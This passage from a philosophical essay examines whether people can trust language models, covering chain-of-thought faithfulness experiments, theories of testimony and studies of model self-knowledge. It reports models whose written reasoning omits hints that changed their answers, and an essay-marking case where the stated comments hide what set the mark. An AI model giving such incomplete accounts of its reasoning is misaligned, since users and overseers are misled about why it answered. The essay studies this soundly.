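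Nisbett and Wilson admitted several weaknesses. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Position may also have been one of several causes, so a shopper could have been right that something else mattered more. The researchers had also chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observed that although Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, no experimental research programme was continuing its work.

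*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study confuse a decision with its causes. Introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding, not what started it. A shopper might say that she compared the pairs and chose the last because it felt smoothest, and this could accurately describe what went through her mind. If so, the study gives little reason to distrust her account.

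The criticism seems fair as a defence of introspection, but it does not justify her belief about the stockings. The last pair may have felt smoothest only because it was last. Like Jill, whose fear made Jack's face look angry, she would then be honest about how things seemed but unaware that the last pair would have felt smoothest whatever the stockings were like.

### The reasoning that language models write out

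Many language models now produce reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and those trained to do this at length are called reasoning models. Unlike a shopper's explanation, this reasoning comes before the answer, and the software feeds it back into the model as the answer is produced, so it can help cause the answer. But the model also receives the user's question and any other text in the prompt, which can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

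Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* to the extent that its steps match the process that led to the answer (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025). Because that process is hard to inspect directly, they often use a test much like the stocking study. They give a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the answer changes to B, the hint probably caused the change, although answers also vary somewhat by chance. The researchers then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

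Anthropic used this method with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using it only 25% of the time on average, and that of DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The passages that left this out tended to be longer than those that included it, so lack of space was not the cause. Both models date from early 2025, and later models may behave differently.

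A larger experiment from March 2026 suggests that it matters whether one reads a model's reasoning or its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. Among 10,506 answers influenced by a misleading hint, the preliminary reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, but the final answer shown to the user did so in only about 33%. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

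These rates determine how much a reader can learn when a text mentions no improper influence. Suppose a hint or other improper influence decides 10 of every 100 answers, and a text mentions such an influence only when there is one. A reader who sees only final answers, and sets aside those that mention an influence, is left with about 97, of which nearly 7 were improperly influenced. The risk for each remaining answer is about 7%, down from 10%. If she can read the preliminary reasoning and sets aside answers in the same way, the risk falls to a little over 1%. If the reasoning mentioned influences only 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did, the risk would fall to just under 8%. Some chatbots show users only the answer or a summary of the reasoning, so users may not be able to see the most informative text.

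The 88% figure may be too high, because *Why Models Know But Don't Say* identified mentions by searching for keywords, and a passage can refer to a hint without showing that the answer depended on it. *Lie to Me* (2026) considers how to judge whether a hint is "load-bearing", meaning that the written argument depends on it. Because the studies differ in how they judge mentions, and in their models and hints, the rise from 25% to 88% isn't reliable evidence of progress.

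The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks with no hints added. One sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to opposite questions, such as "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse. At least one of those answers is wrong, and if the model supports each "yes" with different considerations, it probably fitted them to the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better than others, but their reasoning was still not entirely faithful.

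Written reasoning is likely to be more faithful when the model cannot do the task without it. Earlier researchers tested whether a model's answer depended on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same after these changes, it did not depend on the written steps. *Lie to Me* reports that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

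In *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"* (2025), Sydney Von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, changed the hints so that a model had to do some work to extract the answer. In those cases the reasoning almost always showed the model using the hint. This is reassuring about anything complicated enough to need written steps, but less reassuring about a professor's opinion or a job applicant's name, which can affect an answer without any calculation.

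### Whether unfaithful reasoning can justify a reader

Reasoning is unfaithful when the stated steps did not produce the model's answer and so were not the model's basis for it. Those steps may still justify a reader in believing the answer.

A reader can be justified in believing a model's answer because of the reasons it gives, even if the model did not rely on them. Suppose a hint causes a model to answer that the sum of two odd numbers is always even, and the model also produces a proof. Any odd number is twice some whole number, plus one, so the sum of two of them is (2m + 1) + (2n + 1) = 2(m + n + 1), which is even. A reader who follows each step has an excellent reason to believe the conclusion, regardless of where the model's answer came from. Similarly, a juror who worked through the superstitious lawyer's argument could be justified in believing that the client was innocent, without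 sharing the lawyer's faith in the cards. In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check the steps in place of the reader.

The reader has to check every step, and the argument has to be complete. No further fact can overturn a valid proof from true premises, but further facts can overturn most arguments about the world. A model might list five true findings in favour of a medicine and leave out two serious studies against it, and checking the five would not reveal the omission. The reader therefore has reason to care how the list was made, because a list assembled to fit a conclusion is weaker evidence than one from an open search.

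A model's written reasoning can be accurate without giving a reader grounds for believing that it shows how the model reached its answer. Suppose a teacher uses a model to mark essays, and the reasoning beside one mark describes a clear thesis, thin evidence and a good conclusion. All three comments may be true even if the mark was determined by a note in the margin asking for a high one. In that case, an essay with the same strengths and faults but without the note might have got a different mark. By checking the comments against the essay, the teacher may get good grounds for believing them, but not for believing that they explain the mark. If she knows how often written reasoning leaves out what changed an answer, she also has a defeater, which here is a reason to doubt that the comments explain the mark.

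## Testimony, from people and from language models

A teacher can check a model's comments on an essay by reading the essay. But people often cannot check the reasons for a claim, or get none, and have only the word of whoever made it. The man who heard the Sydney Harbour Bridge's opening date from a historian is in this position, and so is almost everyone who knows their own date of birth. Philosophers use the word *testimony* both for telling someone something and for the belief that comes from taking the teller's word. They disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe what people tell her, and about whether a language model's answers are testimony.

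### Reasons to trust and the right to trust

If a friend you know to be a reliable sports reporter says your team won last night, you are justified in believing her. If a stranger says so, and you have no idea how often he tells the truth but no reason to doubt him, it is much less clear that you are justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* uses these two cases to introduce the central dispute about testimony.

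Reductionists, whose view goes back at least to David Hume, hold that a hearer is justified in believing testimony only if she has positive reasons to think it reliable. Those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony, and she must have no defeater. On this view, testimony justifies beliefs only through perception, memory and inference. She hears what the speaker says, remembers that such statements have usually been right, and infers that this one probably is too. Reductionists argue that without the requirement for positive reasons, she could justifiably believe any blogger she knew nothing against.

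One version of reductionism requires reasons to think that people *in general* tell the truth. C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody could collect such reasons without relying on testimony. A hearer might check Alice's word against Bill's, but then she has to check Bill's against Carly's, and she either comes back to Alice or never finishes. She also doesn't have time to confirm enough claims about history, medicine and biology herself. Elizabeth Fricker, who is a reductionist, adds that "testimony in general" is too mixed a category. For example, your friends are probably very reliable about which music they like and less so about politics.

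Fricker therefore asks only for reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. If a friend has often told you he has a new puppy, and you have always found one when you visited, you don't need a third party to tell you that he is reliable about puppies. This avoids the circle but is hard to apply to young children. A three-year-old has not lived long enough to confirm many of her parents' reports, yet it seems absurd to say that she is never justified in believing them. She first learns the meanings of words, and much else that she will later use to check other people's claims, by believing her parents.

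Adults sometimes seem to be in the same position. A tourist newly arrived in a country asks a passer-by for directions to her hotel, knowing nothing about him. Tim Kenyon replies for the reductionists that the situation can give her reasons to believe him. For example, people who live nearby usually know the streets, and few of them gain anything by misleading a tourist. This is a good answer for the tourist, but a three-year-old doesn't yet know such things about how people behave.

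Non-reductionists, including Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century and Coady and Tyler Burge in the twentieth, hold that a hearer may believe what people tell her unless she has a defeater. Reid compared testimony to perception, since people do not need to prove their eyes are reliable before they believe what they see. He thought people are naturally disposed to tell the truth, to believe what others say, and to sense when someone should not be trusted.

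Jennifer Lackey's best-known objection to non-reductionism involves aliens. You see some aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English. According to the notebook, hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no evidence that the aliens are lying or mistaken, so non-reductionism seems to permit you to believe the story. But you have no idea whether aliens keep diaries, write fiction or use these words as we do, so it would be irrational to believe it.

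A non-reductionist could answer that the strangeness of the source is itself a defeater. But then a hearer may trust only speakers who seem ordinary, and recognising a speaker as ordinary looks very much like having a positive reason to trust them.

On Lackey's own hybrid view, the hearer needs only enough positive reasons to make it not irrational to rely on the speaker. The speaker must also be reliable, which supplies the rest of the justification. Lackey hopes that a small child can meet the weaker requirement on the hearer, while a person with the aliens' notebook cannot. Fricker has proposed a simpler compromise, on which adults need positive reasons and young children do not. This gives sensible results, but does not explain why growing up should change what justifies a belief. Lackey's view avoids that problem, but it makes the hearer's justification depend partly on the speaker's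 reliability, which she may be unable to check.

### How well people detect false testimony

It would matter less which side was right if hearers could tell when a speaker was lying or mistaken. Kourken Michaelian and Joseph Shieber argue from social psychology that people are not very good at this. They conclude that if a hearer's reasons have to come from monitoring each speaker for signs of falsehood, people have far less justification from testimony than they suppose. Dan Sperber, and separately Paul Harris and colleagues, have argued the opposite on empirical grounds.

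How much a hearer gains from vigilance depends on how honest and well informed the speakers are. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 statements made in a town are true. A resident who believes all of them is right 95% of the time. Her neighbour rejects half of the false statements but also a tenth of the true ones. He believes 855 true statements and 25 false ones, so about 97% of what he believes is true. His vigilance improves his accuracy by two percentage points, but he misses 95 truths. If only 500 of every 1,000 statements were true, the same skill would raise his accuracy from 50% to 64%, a large improvement, but he would still be badly informed.

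So even if Michaelian and Shieber are right about the psychology, most of what people believe on testimony could still be true, because most speakers could be truthful. Their argument does more damage to the idea that hearers justify their beliefs by judging each statement as they hear it. A reductionist can instead rely on other evidence, such as a speaker's record or what the speaker stands to gain.

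Vigilance can also be useful even when people are bad at spotting lies. Friends who miss a lie at first may discover it later and trust the liar less from then on. The fear of losing their trust may keep people honest even if nobody can recognise a lie from a face or tone of voice. This protection works only if speakers care what others think of them.

### Whether a speaker has to know

Many philosophers have thought that testimony can only pass knowledge on, so that a hearer cannot learn from a speaker's word anything the speaker does not know. Memory seems to work the same way, since nobody can know something today by remembering it if she did not know it before.

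Lackey tests this with the case of Stella, a creationist who teaches biology to nine-year-olds. Stella has read the textbooks and tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, but her religious commitments prevent her from believing it. Since knowledge requires belief, she does not know it. Her pupils believe her and seem to come to know it.

The case is persuasive because Stella's statements depend on the textbooks rather than her convictions. If the textbooks had named a different ancestor, she would have taught that instead. Her pupils are therefore better placed than those of a sincere teacher who believes whatever he half remembers from television.

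Lackey's other case is less clear. An optometrist tells Persia that his eye drops will make her sight unreliable for three hours. He is usually right, but this time the drops have no such effect. Persia ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park, and later tells a friend about it. She is not justified in believing that she saw a badger, because the warning is a defeater. Her friend knows nothing about the drops and has good reason to trust her. Lackey concludes that the friend knows there was a badger. The friend does seem justified, but it is doubtful that he knows. Persia would have been just as sure if the drops had impaired her sight, so he might easily have heard the same confident report when the animal was really a cat.

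An organisation can even state something that none of its members believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a United Nations commission whose members divided up the research for a report on population. One member might have found that North America's population was rising, another that Central America's was steady, and a third that South America's was falling. Nobody had seen all the findings, so nobody believed the combined claim until the report came out. Yet a reader could surely learn it from the report.

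### The speaker's promise and the speaker's record

Richard Moran and other defenders of the *assurance view* think this attention to evidence misses what is special about being told something. Someone who tells you that the ice cream shop is open gives you a sentence from which you can draw conclusions, but she also vouches for the claim and invites you to trust her. On this view, her assurance is at least part of what justifies your belief.

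Defenders of the view say that an assurance is not evidence. A fingerprint on the shop's counter is evidence that you were there even if you left it by accident, but an assurance supports a claim only because the speaker intends it to.

Lackey replies with an example. Evelyn eavesdrops as your friend tells you that the shop is open. She knows as much about your friend as you do and judges speakers equally well. Your friend doesn't know Evelyn is there and has given an assurance only to you, but your belief seems no better justified than Evelyn's. The assurance does give you a right to complain if the shop turns out to be closed, but that right concerns what your friend owes you and doesn't make you more likely to be right.

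Vouching may still matter as evidence, because a person who vouches for a claim usually has more to lose if it is false, and so more reason to check it first. Evelyn can take account of this as well as you can. Treating assurance as evidence also avoids another objection to the assurance view, which seems to require a hearer to understand the speaker's intentions about the hearer's beliefs. Children generally cannot do this until about age five or six, but they learn from what people tell them long before that.

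Sanford Goldberg also looks beyond the hearer, but to the speaker's reliability. Wilma knows that Fred is a highly reliable speaker. He tells her that Barney has been at a stonecutters' conference all day, and she believes him. In one version, Fred knows this is true, and in the other he has made it up, which he has never done before, and is right only by luck. Wilma is equally careful in both versions, and Fred seems equally sincere, but she appears to know where Barney was only in the first. Goldberg concludes that the process that justifies her belief includes what happened in Fred's mind as well as in hers.

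Goldberg's argument is convincing about knowledge but less convincing about justification. When Fred invents the story, one can say that Wilma, like Smith in Gettier's example, is justified but does not know. Goldberg has to deny that her case is like Smith's.

David Barnett's objection adds to the doubt. Rebecca tells you that traffic is bad on one motorway, and Umar tells you that another is clear. Rebecca is reliable and Umar is not, but you have no reason to trust one over the other. If your justification depends on the speaker's reliability, you should believe Rebecca and not Umar. That is odd advice for you, but a third person who knew both of their records would use the difference to decide which of your beliefs about the traffic to rely on.

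### The case that models do not testify

A language model produces sentences that look like a speaker's, but it is controversial whether anyone is speaking. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that machines cannot give testimony. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To assert something is to perform an action. The speaker commits herself to the claim and to what follows from it, and takes responsibility for defending it with reasons.
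2. Only someone whom others can hold responsible for her actions can make such a commitment.
3. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for its outputs.
4. Therefore machines cannot assert anything, and so cannot testify.

The first two premises come from the philosopher Robert Brandom. He imagines a two-year-old who walks confidently into a room and announces that the house is on fire. The child does not know that this is a reason to pick up her favourite toy and run, so she cannot really mean what she says. For Brandom, understanding a claim involves knowing which other claims and actions it commits the speaker to.

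Sparrow and Flenady think that almost everyone who has considered the third premise accepts it. They themselves argue that it makes sense to hold something responsible only if it could feel remorse or suffer punishment, and that we recognise such feelings through faces and bodies of a kind machines lack. They acknowledge that this is controversial, but point out that any other reason for denying that machines are responsible would support their argument equally well.

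Sparrow and Flenady infer that there is a "testimony gap". On their view, a machine's output is worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for it, but the people who would have to do so, such as a doctor using a diagnostic system, often cannot verify it themselves. Sparrow and Flenady suggest that people seldom notice the gap because somebody, such as a manufacturer or a regulator, has usually vouched for a machine before they use it.

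Calling a model's output "worthless" is too strong, as another of Brandom's examples shows. A parrot has been trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red, and it does so reliably. It understands nothing about colour and asserts nothing, but anyone who knows about its training can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as she could from a light sensor. Sparrow and Flenady accept this, and allow that a person can observe a machine for long enough to conclude that its outputs match the facts. They insist only that she is then responsible for relying on it. Their argument therefore allows a model's output to support a belief, as long as the support doesn't come from treating the output as testimony.

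Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025; "LLM" means "large language model") reaches a similar conclusion by considering how people use one another's assertions. When someone asserts something, her hearers take her to believe it for good reasons and to be willing to answer questions about it. She also stakes some of her reputation on it, so they can adjust how much they trust her in future. Benson-Tilsen argues that the text of current models has no such mind behind it, so nobody has asserted the claims in it.

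The essay is mainly a complaint about people who publish a model's text as if they had written it. Benson-Tilsen adds that this would be wrong even if models had minds, because the text would still not be the publisher's own testimony. One of Benson-Tilsen's reasons is that hearers need to trace claims to their origins. Suppose David wants to exclude Alice from a group because Carol says she is a liar and Bob says she is a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, David has only one witness but may think he has two. That kind of mistake is harder to discover when a text has no identifiable source.

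A user can ask a chatbot what it meant or why it gave an answer, and it will reply, but the experiments with planted hints suggest that the reply may leave out what determined the answer. Models also have reputations of a sort, because people compare their error rates and stop using the worse ones. A developer may lose customers and work to improve its product. But when a model makes a particular claim, there is no speaker who hesitates because she would be ashamed to get it wrong.

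Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that language models are not cooperative speakers. Almotahari reasons that cooperative speakers care about getting things right for their listeners, which is a form of respect, and that people ought to respect those who respect them. If language models were cooperative speakers, we would therefore owe them respect of this kind, and Almotahari holds that we do not. Someone unsure whether models care about anything would probably be equally unsure whether we owe them respect, so the argument is unlikely to settle the question for her.

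### Instruments and "AI-testimony"

If models do not testify, we could treat them as instruments instead. Ernest Sosa holds that people can trust their senses by default, because evolution has made those senses generally reliable, but that they need a rational basis for trusting an instrument. They normally get this basis by seeing the instrument repeatedly give correct results. Roxanne had no such basis for trusting her fuel gauge, because she had never compared its readings with anything else.

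Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, objects that theories of instruments do not suit devices that use language. The fuel in a tank moves the needle of a gauge, and philosophers have asked whether the gauge works and whether the driver can read it. They have paid little attention to instruments that produce sentences with content. Theories of testimony deal with such content but assume that the speaker is human. Freiman therefore proposes a separate category, "technology-based beliefs", for beliefs that come from a device's output in words. The category does not imply that the device is a person.

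A later article, *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024), identifies three assumptions that lead philosophers to exclude machines as testifiers. A testifier must intend to testify, others must be able to judge her as rational and responsible, and they must be able to trust her in the full sense, in which she could betray them and not merely fail. Goldberg, for example, observes that if a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or our use of the program, but not the computer. Fricker calls automatic railway station announcements "fake testimony".

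The assumption about intention is the weakest of these, because a reader can learn from a diary that its author never meant anyone to see. Fricker agrees that a passenger can go on believing train announcements after discovering that no live person is making them. The passenger's justification presumably comes from her experience of railways.

Freiman accepts that machines lack all three features and defines "AI-testimony" without them. The output must express a claim, or something from which the user can infer one. An AI system must have generated it with no other human directly involved. This rules out a defibrillator that plays recorded instructions and a phone that reads out a brother's text message, but not a chatbot that looks up the number of vaccine doses given so far and puts it in a sentence. Receiving the output must also feel similar to hearing or reading the same thing from a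 person.

According to Freiman, a person gains knowledge by AI-testimony if these conditions hold and the claim is true. These requirements are not sufficient, because a chatbot could invent an opening date for an obscure footbridge and happen to get it right. The output would meet every condition, but the user would not know the date, just as William did not know how his coin would land. The definition is more useful for identifying a kind of source than for deciding when to believe it. The requirement that the output feel like human speech is even less relevant to truth, although it may explain why users are tempted to trust a chatbot as they would a person.

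Philosophers are still debating the proposal. In *How is "AI testimony" possible*, Weng Hong (2026) describes Freiman's category as a middle ground between humans and technological objects, and defends a non-anthropocentric idea of "technological testimony".

Whatever we call them, language models are harder to judge by their track record than most instruments. A thermometer measures one quantity, so if its readings have been right all week, they will probably be right tomorrow. A language model produces answers about bridges, medicines and court cases, and its record on bridges is weak evidence of its accuracy on medicines. It is also harder to say which of its past answers count as similar to a new one, which is the generality problem again.

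### Learning from a source that knows nothing

People might gain knowledge from a language model even if it neither testifies nor knows anything. Baggio's *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems* considers the principle that a hearer can know something solely on a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it. Philosophers call this a *counter-closure* principle because it goes from the hearer's knowledge back to the speaker's, whereas closure principles go from knowledge of premises to knowledge of conclusions.

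Baggio compares the creationist Stella with an imaginary diagnostic system called HealthBot-X. A man named Tom has had unexplained muscle weakness, pain and episodes of paralysis for over five years. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and medical history, and the system suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare condition, and recommends an antibody test. Tom's doctors review the suggestion, come to believe it, and confirm it. Like Stella, the system does not believe what it states, but its output depends on good sources. Baggio concludes that if Stella's pupils can gain knowledge from her, Tom's doctors can gain it from HealthBot-X.

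One objection is that the doctors owe their knowledge to the antibody test. Baggio answers, following Lackey, that if the source had believed the diagnosis, we would credit it with helping the doctors learn it. But a source can help someone learn something without being her only basis for believing it, just as a smoke alarm can help a man discover a fire that he then sees for himself. A better test of the principle would be a doctor who accepted the diagnosis without the antibody test. Whether she knew it would depend largely on how often the system was right about such cases.

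A defender of the principle can also adopt a weaker one, which requires only that somebody at the start of the chain know. Stella's lesson meets this requirement if the people who wrote her textbooks know about human evolution. A chatbot's answer about the Sydney Harbour Bridge also meets it if the people who wrote its training text knew the date. Lackey replies that another creationist might have written Stella's textbooks.

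Baggio has a better counterexample in AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It produced structures that biologists had been unable to work out, so nobody knew them beforehand. If biologists can know a structure from its prediction, then knowledge can begin with a source that has none. However, they would hardly be relying on the prediction alone. Anyone with good reason to trust a new prediction trusts it because earlier ones matched structures that scientists had established by experiment.

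Stella also differs from HealthBot-X in that she is responsible for what she teaches, even though she doesn't believe it. Parents can complain to her, and the head teacher can ask her to justify a lesson. This matters for Sparrow and Flenady's argument because her case shows at most that a testifier need not know that what she says is true, and leaves open whether she must be answerable for it.

### The difference it makes to a user

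Whether a model's output counts as testimony matters much more to a non-reductionist than to a reductionist. Suppose a woman uses a chatbot for the first time and asks when a footbridge opened. If the answer is testimony, a non-reductionist can say that she may believe it unless she has a defeater. Otherwise, she needs some other justification. A reductionist would require positive reasons either way.

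A non-reductionist might try to extend the default right to models. Their training text comes mostly from people, many of whom were trying to tell the truth, and developers train models further to give accurate answers. Perhaps this gives models something like the natural disposition to speak truthfully that Reid attributed to people. But training may also reward answers for pleasing people, and we would need to measure how often the answers are true. Anyone who defends her trust in a model by describing its training is giving positive reasons for that trust, so she is not relying on a default right.

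A default right would also be a poor guide to a new kind of source. Until recently, a reader who found a clear and relevant answer to her question could assume that a person had written it, and that people usually know something about the subjects they choose to write about. Software can now produce an equally clear answer whether or not anyone knows it to be true. This puts a first-time user in a similar position to the finder of the aliens' notebook, although she has probably heard much more about chatbots than he has about aliens.

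What others have told the first-time user about the chatbot can justify her in believing its answer. If a friend who uses it for work says that it is usually right about well-known bridges, she can take her friend's word and infer that its answer about a well-known bridge is probably right. A person has then vouched for the machine, as Sparrow and Flenady require. The friend's recommendation does not cover the chatbot's answer about the obscure footbridge.

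Someone who has kept her own record of the chatbot's accuracy does not need the friend. Suppose she has checked 50 of the chatbot's dates for local footbridges against the council's archive and found 47 correct. If she now asks for another date of the same kind, she has good reason to think it about 94% likely to be right, with some allowance for the small number of checks. She does not need to decide whether the chatbot asserts anything or could feel ashamed of an error. But her inference is weaker if the developer has since replaced the model, and worthless if she actually checked the dates against a website that had copied them from the same chatbot.

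The distinction matters again when she passes the date on. If she tells her brother that the footbridge opened in 1911, he gets ordinary testimony from a person he trusts and will probably assume she knows. If she says a chatbot gave her the date and is usually right about such things, he can judge how far to rely on it. If a neighbour later gives him the same date from the same chatbot, he can also avoid David's mistake of counting one source twice.

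## Whether language models answer by a reliable process

A woman who has checked 50 of a chatbot's dates for footbridges and found them correct has evidence that it dates footbridges reliably, even if she doesn't know how it produces the dates. Some researchers think that a good record doesn't address the main problem. In their view, a language model never evaluates whether a claim is true, so even its correct answers are supported only by plausible wording.

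### Epistemia

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) defend this view at length in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They describe text generation as a random walk, guided by learnt probabilities, through a network of words and parts of words. They argue that this procedure distinguishes likely continuations from unlikely ones, but not true ones from false ones.

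They also compare human judgement with text generation in seven stages and find a "fault line" at each. For example, models start from text rather than perception, and they pick up correlations rather than reason about causes. On this account, they also cannot notice that they don't know something and withhold judgement, as people can. They call the resulting situation "Epistemia", in which plausible wording replaces evaluation and the user feels that she knows something without having judged it. One of the idea's proponents writes in Scientific American that models correlate where humans judge.

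Quattrociocchi and colleagues say Epistemia persists even when the answers are accurate. They do not expect larger models or search tools to remove it, because these make the answers more convincing without adding anything that evaluates them.

The contrast between what fits the patterns of the training text and what is true is less sharp than it sounds, since a claim often fits those patterns because it is true. Many writers have given March 1932 as the opening date of the Sydney Harbour Bridge because that is when it opened. If it had opened in 1931, they would have written that instead, and training would have made 1931 the likely continuation. No step of the walk involves checking the bridge, but the probabilities still depend on when it opened. Stella's lessons on evolution depended on the facts in a similar way, through textbooks she did not believe.

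The argument therefore also needs the premise that plausible answers are often false and that nothing in the system detects when they are. Experiments are needed to test this premise.

### How models rated news sites

The thesis builds on an experiment in which models judged news outlets. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, an early version of the work, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) collected the home pages of 2,302 English-language news sites. NewsGuard, which rates news sites by set criteria such as accuracy and transparency, had rated 1,196 of them reliable and 1,106 unreliable. The researchers gave the text of each page to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 and asked each model for a rating and keywords to explain it, without defining "reliable".

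The models recognised between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini called 33% of those unreliable. All three judged reliable right-leaning sites more harshly than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Some of the disagreement with NewsGuard may be due to missing information, since NewsGuard also considers things a home page may not show, such as how an outlet corrects its mistakes.

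The researchers then gave two of the models only the web address, and the models' ratings hardly got worse. Gemini's F1 score fell from 0.85 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct.

The published version, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), compared six models with expert ratings and human evaluators. Sapienza University's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models* reports that the models' verdicts resembled the experts' on the surface but came from keywords and frequent signals. The published paper's own summary, quoted by Bownds (2025) in *The illusion of judgment in LLMs*, is more cautious, stating only that models "may rely on lexical associations and statistical priors".

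The caution is justified because the keywords are the models' own explanations, and the experiments with planted hints showed that such explanations can leave out what decided an answer. The result with web addresses can also be interpreted more favorably. A person who rates a well-known newspaper from its name alone is relying on its reputation rather than guessing, and other people may have formed that reputation by reading the newspaper carefully. The models may have relied in a similar way on what people had written about these sites.

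Another part of the early study supports the thesis better. For 71 sites, the researchers gave Gemini and GPT-4o mini tools for reading further pages and searching the web, and told them to take as long as they needed. Gemini looked at specific articles for only 21% of the sites and searched the web for 23%, while GPT-4o mini did so for 33% and 20%. These models, at least, usually gave a verdict without making the most obvious checks. If a verdict depends largely on tone, a propagandist who writes calmly will get a better rating than he deserves.

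### Indifference to the truth

Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made a related charge in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024). They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without concern for the truth, unlike a lie, which requires the speaker to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Hicks and his co-authors distinguish "soft" bullshit, which involves only this indifference, from "hard" bullshit, in which the speaker also tries to mislead people about his aims. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least the soft kind. They prefer the term to "hallucination", the usual word for a model's fluent but false output, because it suggests that the model normally perceives things and has misperceived one.

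Like Epistemia, the charge applies to true statements as well as false ones. For example, a man bluffing through a job interview may happen to get every fact right.

Indifference to the truth is a good reason to distrust a person, because usually nothing else would keep his statements accurate. But a thermometer can be accurate without caring about the temperature, because its mercury responds to heat. A language model's output could likewise depend on the facts without the model caring about them, through its training text, later training that rewards correct answers, or a document found by a search. "Bullshit" may be a fair description of how the model produces its sentences, but readers can't infer from that how many of them are false.

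### What models can report about their own knowledge

Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that language models "lack metacognition entirely". Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, which includes knowing what one knows. They add that when a model produces "I'm not sure", the phrase is only more text and does not report any inner signal of doubt. If so, the phrase should be no more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

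Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tested something close to this. They asked several models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, asked whether the model knew the answer to each. They kept the conversations separate so that a model could not simply defend an answer it had just given.

GPT 5.2 answered 85% of the questions correctly. From the published figures one can work out that it had claimed to know about 95% of the questions it got right, but also about 77% of those it got wrong. To compare models, the researchers convert each of these shares into a position on a bell curve and subtract the second from the first:

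d′ = Φ⁻¹(0.95) − Φ⁻¹(0.77) ≈ 0.94 (before rounding the shares)

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations above or below the middle of the curve. A score of 0 means the claims to know carry no information, 1 is moderate, and 2.5 is nearly perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.68.

The measure is needed because simple agreement is misleading. Gemini's claims about whether it knew the answer matched its results on 91% of questions. But it answered 93% of them correctly, so claiming to know every answer would have given 93% agreement.

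When GPT 5.2 said it knew an answer, the probability that the answer was correct rose from 85% to 88%, and when it said it didn't, the probability fell to 54%. A claim to know therefore adds very little information, while a claim not to know is a useful but rare warning, because the model claimed to know 93% of the answers. These results suggest that the model has some self-knowledge, though it is weak.

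Training can improve a model's ability to judge whether it knows an answer. Park and colleagues made many slightly altered copies of small open models and moved each model towards the copies that scored best. A copy earned two points for a right answer it had claimed to know, none for a wrong answer it had claimed to know, and one for any answer it had not claimed to know. The score of one model, Qwen2.5 3B, rose from 0.29 to 1.02, a little above those of the commercial models. The improvement carried over to other languages and to invented facts that the researchers had taught a model beforehand, without training it to judge whether it knew them.

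A trained model may still express doubt based mainly on how a question looks, as a student might doubt her answer to any question with a long Latin name in it. Park and colleagues tried to rule out several such shortcuts, but whether models have real metacognition is still disputed. Either way, a user can learn from the model's warning if it comes more often before wrong answers than before right ones.

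A model has to produce some text, but that text can be "I don't know", and training can make this the likely continuation. The related claim that people can refrain from judging while models "must predict" therefore seems to rest on a confusion.

### A signal that follows agreement

A model's signal of knowing can still mislead in the same way a person's does. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they could answer a question correctly, then divided the probability of "yes" as the next word by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They call the resulting score, which runs from 0 to 1, a *functional* feeling of knowing, and do not claim that the model feels anything.

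They trained this signal in Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. To find questions the model could not answer, they then sampled 16 answers to each of 5,000 trivia questions and kept the 1,149 questions on which all 16 were wrong. On some of these the model gave many different wrong answers, and on others it mostly repeated the same one.

| Share of the 16 answers giving the commonest wrong answer | Questions | Average signal |
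|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 840 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 178 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 71 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 29 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 31 | 0.81 |

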